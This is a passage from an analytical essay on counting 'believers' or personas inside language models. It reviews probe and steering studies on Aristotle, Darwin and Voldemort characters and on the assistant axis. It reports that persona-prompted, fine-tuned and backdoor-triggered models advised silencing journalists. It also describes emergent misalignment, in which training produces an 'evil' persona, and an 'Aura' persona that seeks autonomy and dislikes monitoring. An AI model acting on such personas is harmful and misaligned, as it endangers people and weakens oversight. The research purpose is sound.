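In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole characters. They scored how fully a model adopts a character and, separately, how far the character shifts the model's behaviour towards harm. The 30 test items ranged from "who are you?" to requests for dangerous help. In one, they asked the model to step out of any character and say who it really was. If it still answered as Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, it received the maximum score.

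The researchers turned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 into Voldemort in four ways: with biographical examples in the conversation, a two-sentence system prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning that took effect only when the prompt contained a special marker. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. The researchers then asked each version how a leader could silence critical journalists. The version given examples refused to help. The fine-tuned versions recommended passing restrictive media laws or finding compromising material, and the version with the system prompt advised, in a sinister voice, turning the people against the journalists.

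A researcher who asked only for a name would have counted one believer four times. But a model can also adopt a character thoroughly without becoming more harmful, as happened when the same team had models adopt the character of Marie Curie. Since the second score mostly measures harm, it would not detect a change in Curie's opinions about physics. Models also differ in how readily they take on a character. With the Voldemort system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 out of 1 for adoption and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35.

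On GPT-4.1, the system prompt produced a character at least as deep as ordinary fine-tuning did. This need not conflict with the finding that prompts implant facts only shallowly, because the two teams measured different things. A model can consistently answer as Voldemort while its knowledge of the world stays the same. Developers also commonly train models to give a system prompt priority over a user's requests, so a model that won't break character may only be following the higher-priority instruction.

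Some of the team's early findings shrank or disappeared when they replaced leading questions with open ones. The rate at which Voldemort explained away his knowledge of modern things in character fell from 94 to 55 per cent, and another effect fell from 80 per cent to zero. The team used the open questions for their main results. Most of those results rest on only eight samples per item, although the four versions of Voldemort on GPT-4.1 had 32.

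### Stable contradictions

A believer could pass a test of stability and still contradict itself. Beckmann and Butlin mention work by Douglas and colleagues (2026) on how language models could think of their own identities. In one experiment, a system prompt described a model as, for example, its weights or a certain character, and the model rated how much it would like to switch to various other descriptions. One description contained contradictions, and the models liked it least, which looks like evidence that they prefer to be coherent.

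A later variation on the experiment included many more contradictory descriptions and often gave the model one of them as its own. Models generally rated contradictory descriptions lower, but they often preferred to keep the one they had been given. This tendency was strongest in the weaker models, some of which did not appear to notice the contradictions. More capable models sometimes noticed them and explained them away.

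A model can want to keep a description without believing it, and it might favour whatever its system prompt contains. A researcher who looks only for stability might identify a believer whose beliefs cannot all be true, so consistency needs a separate check.

### A good actor would pass too

An actor who knew Aristotle's part well enough could pass all four tests and believe none of it. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence on this from an unedited model that they told to pretend a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions, but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept their beliefs under that instruction, so they were probably doing something other than pretending. However, the pretending model had been told that the fact was false, and had not been told to keep pretending under scrutiny. A model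 with fuller instructions might have kept up the pretence for longer.

Their other experiment with pretence is more convincing. They trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt labelled a set of claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model stopped giving the false answers. Training on documents that carried a plain warning that they were false, however, still implanted all but the flagrantly false claims. So one way to test whether a model is pretending is to remove its reason to pretend and see whether its answers change.

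This does not work for a believer tied to a prompt, because removing the prompt removes the believer. The researcher would have to leave the prompt in place and give the model a reason to drop the role, perhaps by setting a task it can complete only by using modern physics. If the model still reasons as Aristotle and fails the task, an interpretationist has little left to distinguish playing Aristotle from holding his beliefs. A representationalist would want to examine the model's internal representations.

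### How robust is robust enough

All four tests give results in degrees, so counting believers requires a threshold. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to answer as historical figures defended the figures' outdated claims 14 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent after a more thorough kind of character training. At a threshold of 50 per cent, only the more thorough training produces believers, and at 70 per cent neither kind does. A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the results can therefore choose how many believers to count.

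She can do better by comparing the results with two controls. Models sometimes give up true statements under pressure, so she should measure how often this one defends facts that it states under every prompt, such as that Paris is the capital of France. She should also measure how often it defends arbitrary falsehoods that she has made it state. If these rates are 90 and 10 per cent, a defence rate of 62 per cent is (62 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 65 per cent, of the way from the falsehoods to the facts. A rate of 14 per cent is only 5 per cent of the way.

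This shows her how firm the beliefs are by the model's own standards, but she still has to choose a threshold. Requiring 100 per cent would be unreasonable, because people hold plenty of beliefs less firmly than they hold that Paris is the capital of France. If she only wants to predict answers, she may not need a threshold, since she can use the rates themselves. If she wants to count believers, she needs one and should set it before she runs the tests.

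## Fourth constraint: look for the believers inside the model

Suppose a model always denies that the Earth moves when it plays Aristotle, and affirms it when it answers as the assistant. It might have one record of the facts, which it uses in both roles, plus some knowledge of what Aristotle thought. Or it might have two records, one for each role. Both arrangements could produce the same answers for a long time.

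If a researcher could find these records, she could sort answers without checking whether the resulting groups are consistent. An answer would belong to Aristotle because his record produced it. As with sorting by prompt, she might then find a believer who contradicts himself.

### Four standards for an internal belief

A model can carry information about the Earth without having a belief about it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before we treat it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

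Accuracy requires the representation to separate true statements from false ones on subjects where we expect the model to know the answer. Coherence requires it to respect logic, so that if it marks a statement as probably true, it marks the negation as probably false. Uniformity requires one way of reading the representation to work across subjects, so a method that works for the locations of cities should also work for medicine. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it answers.

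Coherence by itself is too weak, for the same reason that a free partition is. A model trained on a lot of ancient philosophy probably represents which statements Aristotle accepted. This representation is coherent if Aristotle was consistent, but a historian who thinks Aristotle was wrong also has a coherent representation of what he accepted. The use standard helps because the historian does not rely on Aristotle's physics when she drops a stone.

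Accuracy is awkward to apply to a role. If Aristotle is a believer, his belief about the Earth's motion is false, so the researcher can't check her reading of it against the facts. She can start with things he and we agree on, such as whether olives grow in Greece. If her method reads those beliefs correctly while the model is playing Aristotle, she has some reason to trust its readings of his beliefs about astronomy.

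### How a truth probe works

As a model processes text, each of its several dozen layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A truth probe converts one such list into a single score that is high for true statements and low for false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. They ran each statement through the model, recorded the activations at its last token, and searched for weights that would separate the true statements from the false ones.

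If there were only two activations, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the score would be

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*.

Suppose training produces the weights 1.5 and −1, with *b* = −0.5. A statement with activations 2 and 1 then scores 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the probe converts to an 82 per cent probability of being true. A statement with activations 0.5 and 1.5 scores −1.25, which converts to 22 per cent. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a statement's activations lie.

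Raw scores from different models are not comparable, so Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled them to make known false statements average 0 and known true ones average 1. If the false statements had a raw average of −1 and the true ones 3, a raw score of 0 would become 0.25, because it is a quarter of the way from −1 to 3.

A probe that passes this kind of test meets the accuracy standard and, if it works on subjects outside its training data, partly meets the uniformity standard. Passing doesn't show use, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the answer. The probe may also have picked up something that usually accompanies truth, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might track how coherent or likely a statement is.

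### One record or two

Suppose the probe gives "the Earth stands still" a low score whether the model is answering as the assistant or as Aristotle. Then the model seems to have one record of the facts, which it keeps while playing the part of Aristotle. If the score is low for the assistant and high for Aristotle, there is some reason to count two believers.

This comparison requires the probe to work in both roles, but that doesn't suggest there is only one believer. Two believers in one model could use the same direction to mark different statements as true, just as two people can both write in English and disagree about everything. Only matching scores would suggest that they share opinions. A shared direction helps someone looking for several believers, since she can measure them all on one scale.

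If the probe stops working when the role changes, we can't use its scores to tell what Aristotle believes. A low score might mean that he rejects the statement, or that the model represents his acceptance of it along a different direction.

### Conversations that reverse the scores

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Each question appeared twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if the model had given that answer. They recorded the activations at the answer token and trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. Their main measure, the margin, is the factual answer's score minus the non-factual answer's score, summed over a set of questions. It is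 positive when factual answers score higher and negative when the ranking has reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a game in which a user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two questions with false answers followed. The margin on other science questions then became negative. The probe had apparently been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelling the answers by the actual facts. A probe that tracked the expected answer would get the opposite-day examples wrong.

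They then replayed two longer conversations through the model. One was a published exchange in which a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both conversations, the margin for generic facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. For instance, "No" scored as the factual answer to whether the model has subjective experiences early in the first conversation, but "Yes" did by the end.

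The model's accuracy followed the same pattern. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts. The chakra result is more convincing than the consciousness result, because the researchers had to decide which answers about consciousness to count as factual, and philosophers disagree about that.

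Strange content alone did not produce the reversal. When a user asked for a story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model wrote one, the margin barely moved. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved it somewhat more, but much less than the role-like conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues also used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking.

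Lampinen and colleagues take this alternation as a sign of role-play, not of a change in what the model believes. A defender of many believers can agree that no beliefs change without accepting that the model is role-playing. On her hypothesis, two believers with fixed opinions are taking turns in the argument.

Her difficulty is that these believers disagree about very little. The self-declared god still agrees with the assistant about whether sound travels in a vacuum. Two believers who differ only about chakras are hard to distinguish from a single believer whom a user has talked into something. The god was also easy to dislodge. When the researchers added one exchange in which the user called the conversation an evaluation and the model criticised its own replies, the margin moved a good way back but did not fully recover.

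### Roles that leave the scores alone

Sturgeon and colleagues found much smaller changes. They studied 15 historical characters in Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were real people, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character they wrote 120 falsehoods that people of the time believed, such as that an invisible aether transmits light, and another 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

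They compared three kinds of training. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. The second was character training, which starts from a short constitution describing the character's voice and worldview. The model learns to prefer answers that follow the constitution over its own out-of-character answers, then trains on descriptions of itself written in character. The third was training on bad medical advice. This produces emergent misalignment, the broadly "evil" behaviour that training on insecure code can also cause.

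| Training | Shift from false (0) towards true (1) | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary role fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the bottom row, the 0.28 is the shift for false statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the 56 and 82 per cent come from a wider set of 13 categories, which includes harmless errors such as putting Paris in Germany. The misaligned model also defended harmless errors at high rates, although the probe scores for those errors had hardly changed. Some of its tendency to defend false statements is therefore unrelated to what the probe marks as true.

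The 0.124 is the shift for the character's false beliefs minus the shift for the matched falsehoods. It was measured at layer 30, but the 0.28 was measured at layer 56. At layer 56, the same difference for character training is 0.201, so character training comes closer to emergent misalignment than the table suggests.

The ordinary fine-tuned models are the clearest case of a performance. They identified themselves as the character 98 per cent of the time, but the probe scored the character's false beliefs almost the same as before fine-tuning. When challenged, they often withdrew a belief while staying in character. If a model playing Darwin gives up the aether when first asked "Are you sure?" but keeps talking like a Victorian naturalist, it does not seem to have held that belief very firmly.

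Character training gives better evidence of a believer with an old-fashioned worldview. On Llama, it lowered the scores of modern truths that the character's contemporaries rejected, and the trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. But training changes the weights, so the result might be one believer with new opinions instead of a second believer alongside the assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues tested these models with a system prompt that named the character. To show that one model hosts both believers, a researcher would have to remove the prompt and find that the modern opinions come back.

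The truth probe might also be measuring the wrong direction in the model's activations. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate falsehoods the character would have believed from those the character would have rejected, and it was right 95.2 per cent of the time. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's. The model therefore has separate representations of what Darwin would have accepted and what is true.

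A defender could say that this second direction represents Darwin's beliefs, but it could equally represent the sort of knowledge a historian has. To test this, a researcher could alter the activations along this direction while the model is playing Darwin, and give it a task that depends on one of his beliefs without mentioning that belief. If the alteration changes how the model solves the task, the direction meets the use standard. If it changes only the model's answers to questions about what Victorians thought, the direction is more like a historian's knowledge.

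### Why the two studies disagree

Gemma's scores reversed after a conversation, while Llama's barely moved when it took on a historical identity. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference. Lampinen and colleagues found weaker reversals in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 27-billion one, and little change in the 4-billion one. If larger models change more, Llama, with 70 billion parameters, should have changed the most.

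The topics were different, however. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals only on topics the conversation had covered. Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model a description of Darwin, or trained it on answers to general questions such as whether people can change, and then tested it on 120 period beliefs. Most of these had probably never come up, like the generic facts, which did not reverse in Gemma either.

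The choice of probe also makes a big difference. Sturgeon and colleagues measured the effect of character training at layer 56 in three ways on the same models, and the largest result was nearly ten times the smallest. The original model's probe, with its original scale, gave a shift of 0.04. A probe retrained on each character-trained model gave 0.201. Keeping the original probe's direction but resetting the 0 and 1 of its scale for each trained model gave 0.39.

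The probe's accuracy also depends on the layer. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text and then applied it to statements in chat format. At layer 56, it still ranked a true statement above a false one 92 per cent of the time, but around layer 30 it did no better than chance. The 0.201 for character training is therefore more trustworthy than the 0.124.

Finally, the two teams read the activations at different points in the conversation, Lampinen and colleagues at an answer in the model's own turn, and Sturgeon and colleagues at the end of a statement in the user's turn. A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that this could matter. They tracked how assistant-like the activations of a model, Qwen 3 32B, were during a conversation that gradually leads it to describe itself as conscious. When they forced the model to stay assistant-like during its own turns, the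 measure hardly changed during the user's turns. Perhaps the model's character is inactive while the model reads the user's text, and a probe applied there would miss it.

But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they used Slocum and colleagues' method, which puts the statement in the model's own turn. Beckmann and Butlin also measured character rather than truth, in a single conversation. The difference in topic is the best explanation so far, because Lampinen and colleagues' own results show the contrast between discussed topics and generic facts.

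A researcher could test all three explanations at once. She would have one model play Aristotle and discuss astronomy at length but never medicine, then use each team's probe to score his opinions on both subjects, in the user's turn and in the model's. If the astronomy scores reverse and the medical ones don't, whichever probe and turn she uses, the two studies are compatible. That result would also mean that a role changes the record only for what has come up in conversation, so the believer would have very few beliefs of his own.

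### A map of 275 roles

Even if the record changes with the role, the researcher still has to decide where one believer stops and another starts. Aristotle at 40 and Aristotle at 60 are different roles, but few people would count them as two believers. This would be easier if roles inside the model fell into a small number of characters with gaps between them.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped how roles differ inside three models. They used another model to draw up 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts for each. In every role, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as what it thought of people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded the answers that failed to express the role and averaged the activations over the rest, so that each role became a point in activation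 space. (Some became two points, because the researchers kept full and half-hearted performances separate.)

They then found the direction along which the points were most spread out, the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. These directions are called principal components. Four of them accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B, out of thousands of possible directions in each model. The roles therefore differ in relatively few ways.

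The first component was similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant are towards one end, and fantastical or theatrical roles such as bard and ghost are towards the other. The model's default assistant character is near one end of this component but towards the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues define a closely related direction, the assistant axis, by subtracting the average of the roles from the average of the default assistant.

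Pushing the activations away from the assistant end of the axis made models told to act as a lawyer or a debugger more likely to stop identifying as AI systems. Pushing further often made the models respond in a mystical, theatrical style.

A researcher can't count believers by counting components. Towns spread evenly along a road differ in only one dimension, but there may be no natural place to divide them into groups. A few components could also allow many clusters. If roles clustered at the high and low ends of each component, four components would allow 2⁴ = 16 clusters and 19 would allow 524,288. To find out whether there are clusters, a researcher has to look for gaps between the points, whatever the number of dimensions.

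The map also doesn't show what anyone believes. Each point averages over the content and style of 1,200 answers, and most of the questions were chosen to bring out personality, so a hermit and a ghost could be close together on the map and still disagree about whether the Earth moves.

### Shared scale, different preferences

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) investigated whether different characters in one model use the same internal machinery. They studied preferences instead of beliefs. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, and used these choices to score how much each model favoured each task. They then trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's activations.

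The researchers trained the probe only on the default assistant, which prefers harmless tasks, then tested it on a character they had prompted to be evil. Under the assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless tasks on the same subjects. Under the evil character in Gemma, they scored 1.15 points higher. The reversal might have come from the wording of the evil prompt, so the researchers trained a similar probe on a separate system that only encodes what a text is about. Under the evil character, that probe still scored the harmful tasks lower.

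The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. If the probe had encoded only the assistant's preferences, its predictions for the evil character should have had a similar negative correlation with that character's choices. Instead the correlation was 0.243, which is weak, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation, but positive. Across all seven characters in the study, a probe trained on any one of them predicted any other's preferences better than one would expect from the similarity between their preferences.

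The researchers also added the assistant's preference direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across six characters in Gemma, this changed how often the favoured task was chosen, from about 5 per cent at one extreme to about 95 per cent at the other. In the assistant's case, a random direction of the same strength had no effect.

The characters share a preference direction but differ in what scores highly on it. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences that every character leaned towards, as one might expect if a single agent were playing them all, and found no clear sign of one. This favours several sets of preferences over a single agent with fixed tastes of its own. Steering along the direction could make the model choose a task that went against its assigned character, which is hard to explain if the direction tracks compliance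 with the prompt.

Beliefs may not work the same way. To play a villain well, a model has to change its preferences, because a villain wouldn't want to help people. But a villain can, and usually must, believe the same facts as everyone else.

### Are there borders between personas?

Beckmann and Butlin, who both worked on the preference study, organise the evidence under three hypotheses. The first, which they consider well supported, is that certain directions in activation space work like switches, each turning on a wide range of behaviour. Researchers find such a direction, called a persona vector, by comparing a model's activations when it shows a trait with its activations when it suppresses that trait. The strongest evidence comes from emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code can hardly have taught a model new opinions about politics or dinner guests, so it must have made existing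 patterns of behaviour easier to reach.

Their second hypothesis is that these directions together form a space with few dimensions. The evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, and they call it promising but limited because it is a single study of 275 roles in three fairly small models.

The third hypothesis is that this space contains separate regions, each corresponding to a coherent persona. A region of this kind should attract the model, so that different starting points lead to it, and should be hard to leave. Beckmann and Butlin suggest three candidates:

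- the helpful assistant, which developers train the model to be by default
- the evil persona, which models reach after training on quite different bad examples, such as medical advice and advice on extreme sports
- "Aura", Chalmers's name for a persona that claims to be conscious, and which also tends to want autonomy and to dislike being monitored

This is the least supported of the three hypotheses, although it matters most for counting believers. In the conversation that turns the assistant into Aura, the model's position on the assistant axis drifts steadily away from the assistant region. Beckmann and Butlin think this region is hard to leave because the model needs pressure from the user to move. But that doesn't show that the region has a border, since a ball on a level floor also stays where it is until somebody pushes it.

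A better test would be to look for a sudden jump. If there is a border between the assistant and Aura, pushing the activations along the axis in small equal steps should leave the model's opinions much the same for a while, and then change many of them at once. If there are two separate attracting regions, a model that became Aura at one point should also remain Aura for some distance past that point when the steps are reversed. Gradual change in both directions would suggest that there is no border.

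If the regions exist, they support two ways of counting minds. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds. On the model-persona view, a mind consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona, wherever it appears, so someone who loses an account and coaxes Aura back in a new conversation has found the same Aura.

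The model-persona view is hard to combine with the many-believers hypothesis. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who tell Aura incompatible things about recent events in separate, simultaneous conversations. Aura may then believe both, which they compare to one person holding different beliefs at different times. But the many-believers hypothesis requires each believer to be consistent, so its defender would have to divide Aura again by conversation and return to the instance-persona view.

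Aristotle is a poor candidate for a separate believer on both views. Beckmann and Butlin cite Sturgeon and colleagues as evidence that historical characters are shallow roles on top of a persona, and they say there is no Darwin persona. If they are right, sorting by regions would assign most of Aristotle's answers to the assistant playing a role, so the answers that started this discussion would not reveal a second believer.

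### Fitting a probe to any sorting

A critic can object that internal evidence is as easy to fit after the fact as the answers were. Suppose a researcher has twenty answers to ten contested questions and sorts them between two believers in one of the 512 possible ways. She records the model's activations for each answer and looks for a probe that separates the first believer's answers from the second's. She will almost certainly find one, because a probe with *d* weights and a constant can split any set of up to *d* + 1 points into any two groups, except in special cases, such as when two answers have identical activations. Since *d* is in the thousands and she has only twenty points, she could find a probe for any of the other 511 sortings too, so finding one doesn't support the sorting she chose.

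Persona vectors are open to a similar complaint. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, points out that researchers construct these vectors, and that the result depends on which contrast they choose and how they extract the vector. A researcher who contrasts Aristotelian answers with modern ones will find an Aristotle direction, just as one who contrasts answers about cheese with answers about wine will find a cheese direction.

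Both complaints are correct about a probe's success on the data used to build it, but they are much weaker against its success on new answers. A probe fitted to an arbitrary sorting of twenty answers has learned nothing general, so it should do no better than chance on the next twenty. The researcher can check this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. She should also choose the layer before testing, because a useless probe has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least 15 of 20 new answers right. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so if she tries them all, she can expect one or two useless probes to reach that score by luck.

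She also needs to control for the context. When Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 32 facts from a figure's life, the gap in raw probe score between falsehoods the figure would have believed and those he would have rejected widened by 0.88. Facts from the lives of other people in the study widened it by 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts by 0.33. So most of the apparent effect of adopting the persona of a figure such as Darwin came from having facts about historical people in the context.

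Prediction still doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. Lampinen and colleagues say they could not easily test this, because they read the activations after the answer was in place. In a separate experiment, they changed the activations just before the answer, along a direction that normally makes the model more likely to say yes. After the chakra conversation, the same change made it more likely to say no to questions about chakras. An intervention may therefore affect the assistant and another believer differently, so researchers have to test it separately in each prompt condition.

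Loi says that a convincing intervention on a character such as Claude's would change what the model treats as important and how it handles disagreement, across unfamiliar tasks, and not just add characteristic phrases. The equivalent for Aristotle would be to change one of his premises inside the model and test for joint revision. If the researcher makes the change in the weights, she can also ask the assistant about physics. If the assistant's physics changes along with Aristotle's, they probably share a record. If only Aristotle's changes, he may have his own.

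Beckmann and Butlin have done a rough version of this for a whole persona. A model stores some of its activations from earlier in a conversation and uses them when it writes the next reply. They took a conversation that had turned Qwen 3 32B into Aura and shifted the stored activations from the model's own turns by about 15 per cent along the assistant axis. They asked the model ten times who it was. The unedited model called itself a ghost in the machine every time, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary, but nobody could have predicted the difference by sorting the transcript, because the transcript was the same in both cases.

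## The rival readings: one noisy believer, one performer, or no believer

A sorting could meet all four constraints and still be the wrong account of a model's answers, because an account without several believers might predict them just as well. The model may be one believer who answers inconsistently, one performer who knows better than the characters it plays, or something that believes nothing.

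### One number behind sixteen answers

The best evidence for a single believer comes from Smolin and Wilder, who tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used three kinds of case, 500 of each, and in every case the right answer depends on a fact the model is not given. In the first kind, the model reads a patient's profile and decides whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the players who are secretly werewolves, and decides whether to vote someone out. In the third, it reads about a survey experiment with two conditions and predicts which will produce the higher average.

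The researchers gave the model sixteen prompts about each case. In three, they asked how likely the fact was, to be answered as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among five ranges. In the other thirteen, they asked for a decision, and twelve of these specified a probability threshold, a bet or how many times worse one mistake would be than the other. If the model is a single believer, all sixteen answers about a case should reflect the same number, its degree of belief.

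The link they assume between belief and decision is easiest to see in odds (the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite). The odds that the model acts are

(odds of its belief ÷ odds at its threshold)^β,

where β measures how strictly the model keeps to the threshold. Take a threshold of 1/3, which is odds of 1/2, and let β be 3. A belief of 50 per cent has odds of 1, which gives 2³ = 8, so the model acts eight times in nine. A belief of 20 per cent has odds of 1/4, which gives (1/2)³ = 1/8, so it acts once in nine. On this account, contradictory answers can come from noise around one opinion, and they should be most common when that opinion is close to the threshold.

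Smolin and Wilder fitted these links on some cases and tested them on others. For a new patient, they inferred the model's belief from its three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the same in reverse. Concordance, one of their scores, is the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order. For example, if the model chose to test one patient and not another, the prediction should favour testing the first. Guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower.

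### The same charge against one believer

Smolin and Wilder admit that a single number could encode any behaviour if nothing restricted its link to the answers. If yes is written as 1 and no as 0, the answers yes, no, yes, yes become 1011. Read as a binary fraction, 0.1011 is 0.6875. Anyone who knows the encoding can recover all four answers from a "degree of belief" of 0.6875, and thirteen decisions only need more digits. Without limits on the link, attributing the answers to one believer is therefore as trivial as attributing them to several believers without limits on how the answers are sorted.

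The remedy is similar too. The binary trick breaks Smolin and Wilder's rule that a rising belief must move each decision in only one direction, because the second digit goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and then to 1 again as the number rises. If a model kept strictly to thirteen different thresholds, a rising belief would turn its decisions from no to yes one at a time, always in the same order. Only 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns could then occur. Noise allows other patterns, but too much of it makes the predictions measurably worse. The researchers also fix the links before they look at the test cases, much as a defender of several believers has to fix her labels by prompt.

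Giving each case two numbers instead of one barely changed the predictions in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. So there is no sign that one believer states the probabilities while another, with different opinions about the patients, makes the decisions.

They take another check from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests whether the model knows something that its inferred belief leaves out. Among patients whom the model seems to suspect equally of being ill, it might still test the ones who are actually ill more often. Its inferred belief would then be missing some of what it knew, and a second believer might hold that knowledge. Smolin and Wilder found very little such missing knowledge in highly capable models.

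However, none of the sixteen prompts asked the model to answer as somebody else, so a model with a dozen sincere personas could have produced the same results if one of them gave all the answers. The study supports the reading that there is one believer within a prompt condition, but it did not test sorting answers by persona.

A researcher could extend it by asking for the same judgements in several roles. She would have to separate what a character believes from what it wants. Imagine three characters who look at the same patients:

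| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Tests anyone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| Anxious doctor | 8% | 15% | 40% | 10% |
| Medieval physician | 40% | 8% | 15% | 20% |

The anxious doctor tests patient B and the assistant does not, but they agree about how likely the disease is. Their answers can be described with one number for each patient and a different threshold for each role. The medieval physician looks for other signs of illness and ranks the patients differently, so describing his answers takes a second number for each patient. If changing the role only moved the thresholds, the results would favour one believer over several. They would favour several if a second number improved the predictions for new patients and one number was still enough within each role.

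The spread of the answers also helps distinguish one believer from two. A single believer who is unsure about a patient should give probabilities scattered around 50 per cent, while two believers who disagree about her might give answers near 10 and near 90 per cent, with little in between. Two clusters would not establish two believers unless the prompt condition predicted which cluster an answer fell in, because a model can also reach opposite conclusions by chance when it reasons about the same case.

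### Thinking it over twice

Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment gives an idea of how often that happens. They tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each domain. Each model wrote five separate lines of reasoning about each case, and the researchers sampled five independent probability estimates from each line. About half the variance in the answers to a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning, and the rest came from repeated sampling from the same line.

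One could call each line of reasoning a believer. In a further experiment with twenty lines per case, a line's answers usually predicted its other answers better than a different line's answers did, sometimes much better. But the different line's answers still had some predictive success, presumably because all the lines draw on the same training.

Researchers can also always sample another line of reasoning, so the number of lines has no limit. A juror who thought about the same evidence on Monday and again on Tuesday might reach different verdicts, but nobody would conclude that she was two people. Lines of reasoning would be better candidates for believers if they fell into a few types that recurred from case to case. For example, the model might reason as a suspicious player in some games and as a trusting one in others. If a researcher could tell early in a game which type she had, she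 could predict its opinions about the remaining players.

### Bets against one's own forecasts

Several other studies make a single believer look less plausible. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. They showed each model some of a patient's measurements and obtained a probability that she had diabetes, then showed it the rest and obtained a second probability. They also asked how likely the new measurements were if she had diabetes and if she did not.

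These answers determine what the second probability should be. If a model starts at 40 per cent and regards the new evidence as three times as likely in a diabetic as in someone without diabetes, its odds should go from 2:3 to 2:1, or 67 per cent. A model that jumped to 90 per cent would miss by 23 points. Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, had a root-mean-square error of about that size, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of about 50 points. This measure gives extra weight to large misses. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability predicted the diagnosis less well after the extra evidence than before it.

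Part of this may come from the way Pal and colleagues measured belief. They told the model to classify the patient with a single letter, T or F, and took the probability that it would print T as its probability of diabetes. But a model that assigns a 40 per cent probability to diabetes should classify the patient as not diabetic, and it might print F nearly every time. They had tried asking the models to state probabilities in words, but the models often refused to answer such medical questions.

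The choice of confidence measure also greatly affected the results of another of their experiments, which tested whether models defend confident answers more often than doubtful ones. A score of +1 means they always do, and −1 means they do the reverse. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored +0.64 when the researchers measured its confidence by repeated sampling, and −0.89 when they used token probabilities.

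Their betting experiment is harder to explain away. They asked models to forecast questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, such as whether a leading AI company would reach a certain revenue. They then gave the models the market's probability and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A believer who puts an event at 70 per cent when the market's probability is 50 should bet that it will happen. She might move towards the market's figure after seeing it and bet less, but she would still bet on the same side unless she moved past it. No model bet on the side its own forecasts implied more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. Most of the models had bet correctly in artificial cases such as a fair coin, so they could do the calculation.

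Their bets weren't random either. Each model mostly chose the same sides when Pal and colleagues changed the payoff rule, with a correlation of about 85 to 90 per cent. Someone who defends the view that there are several believers may see two here, a forecaster and a gambler, each with its own steady opinions. But a simple habit, such as always backing the favourite, would make the bets equally steady. To count as a believer, the gambler should also show its opinions outside its bets, for instance when it plans for a company that depends on the outcome.

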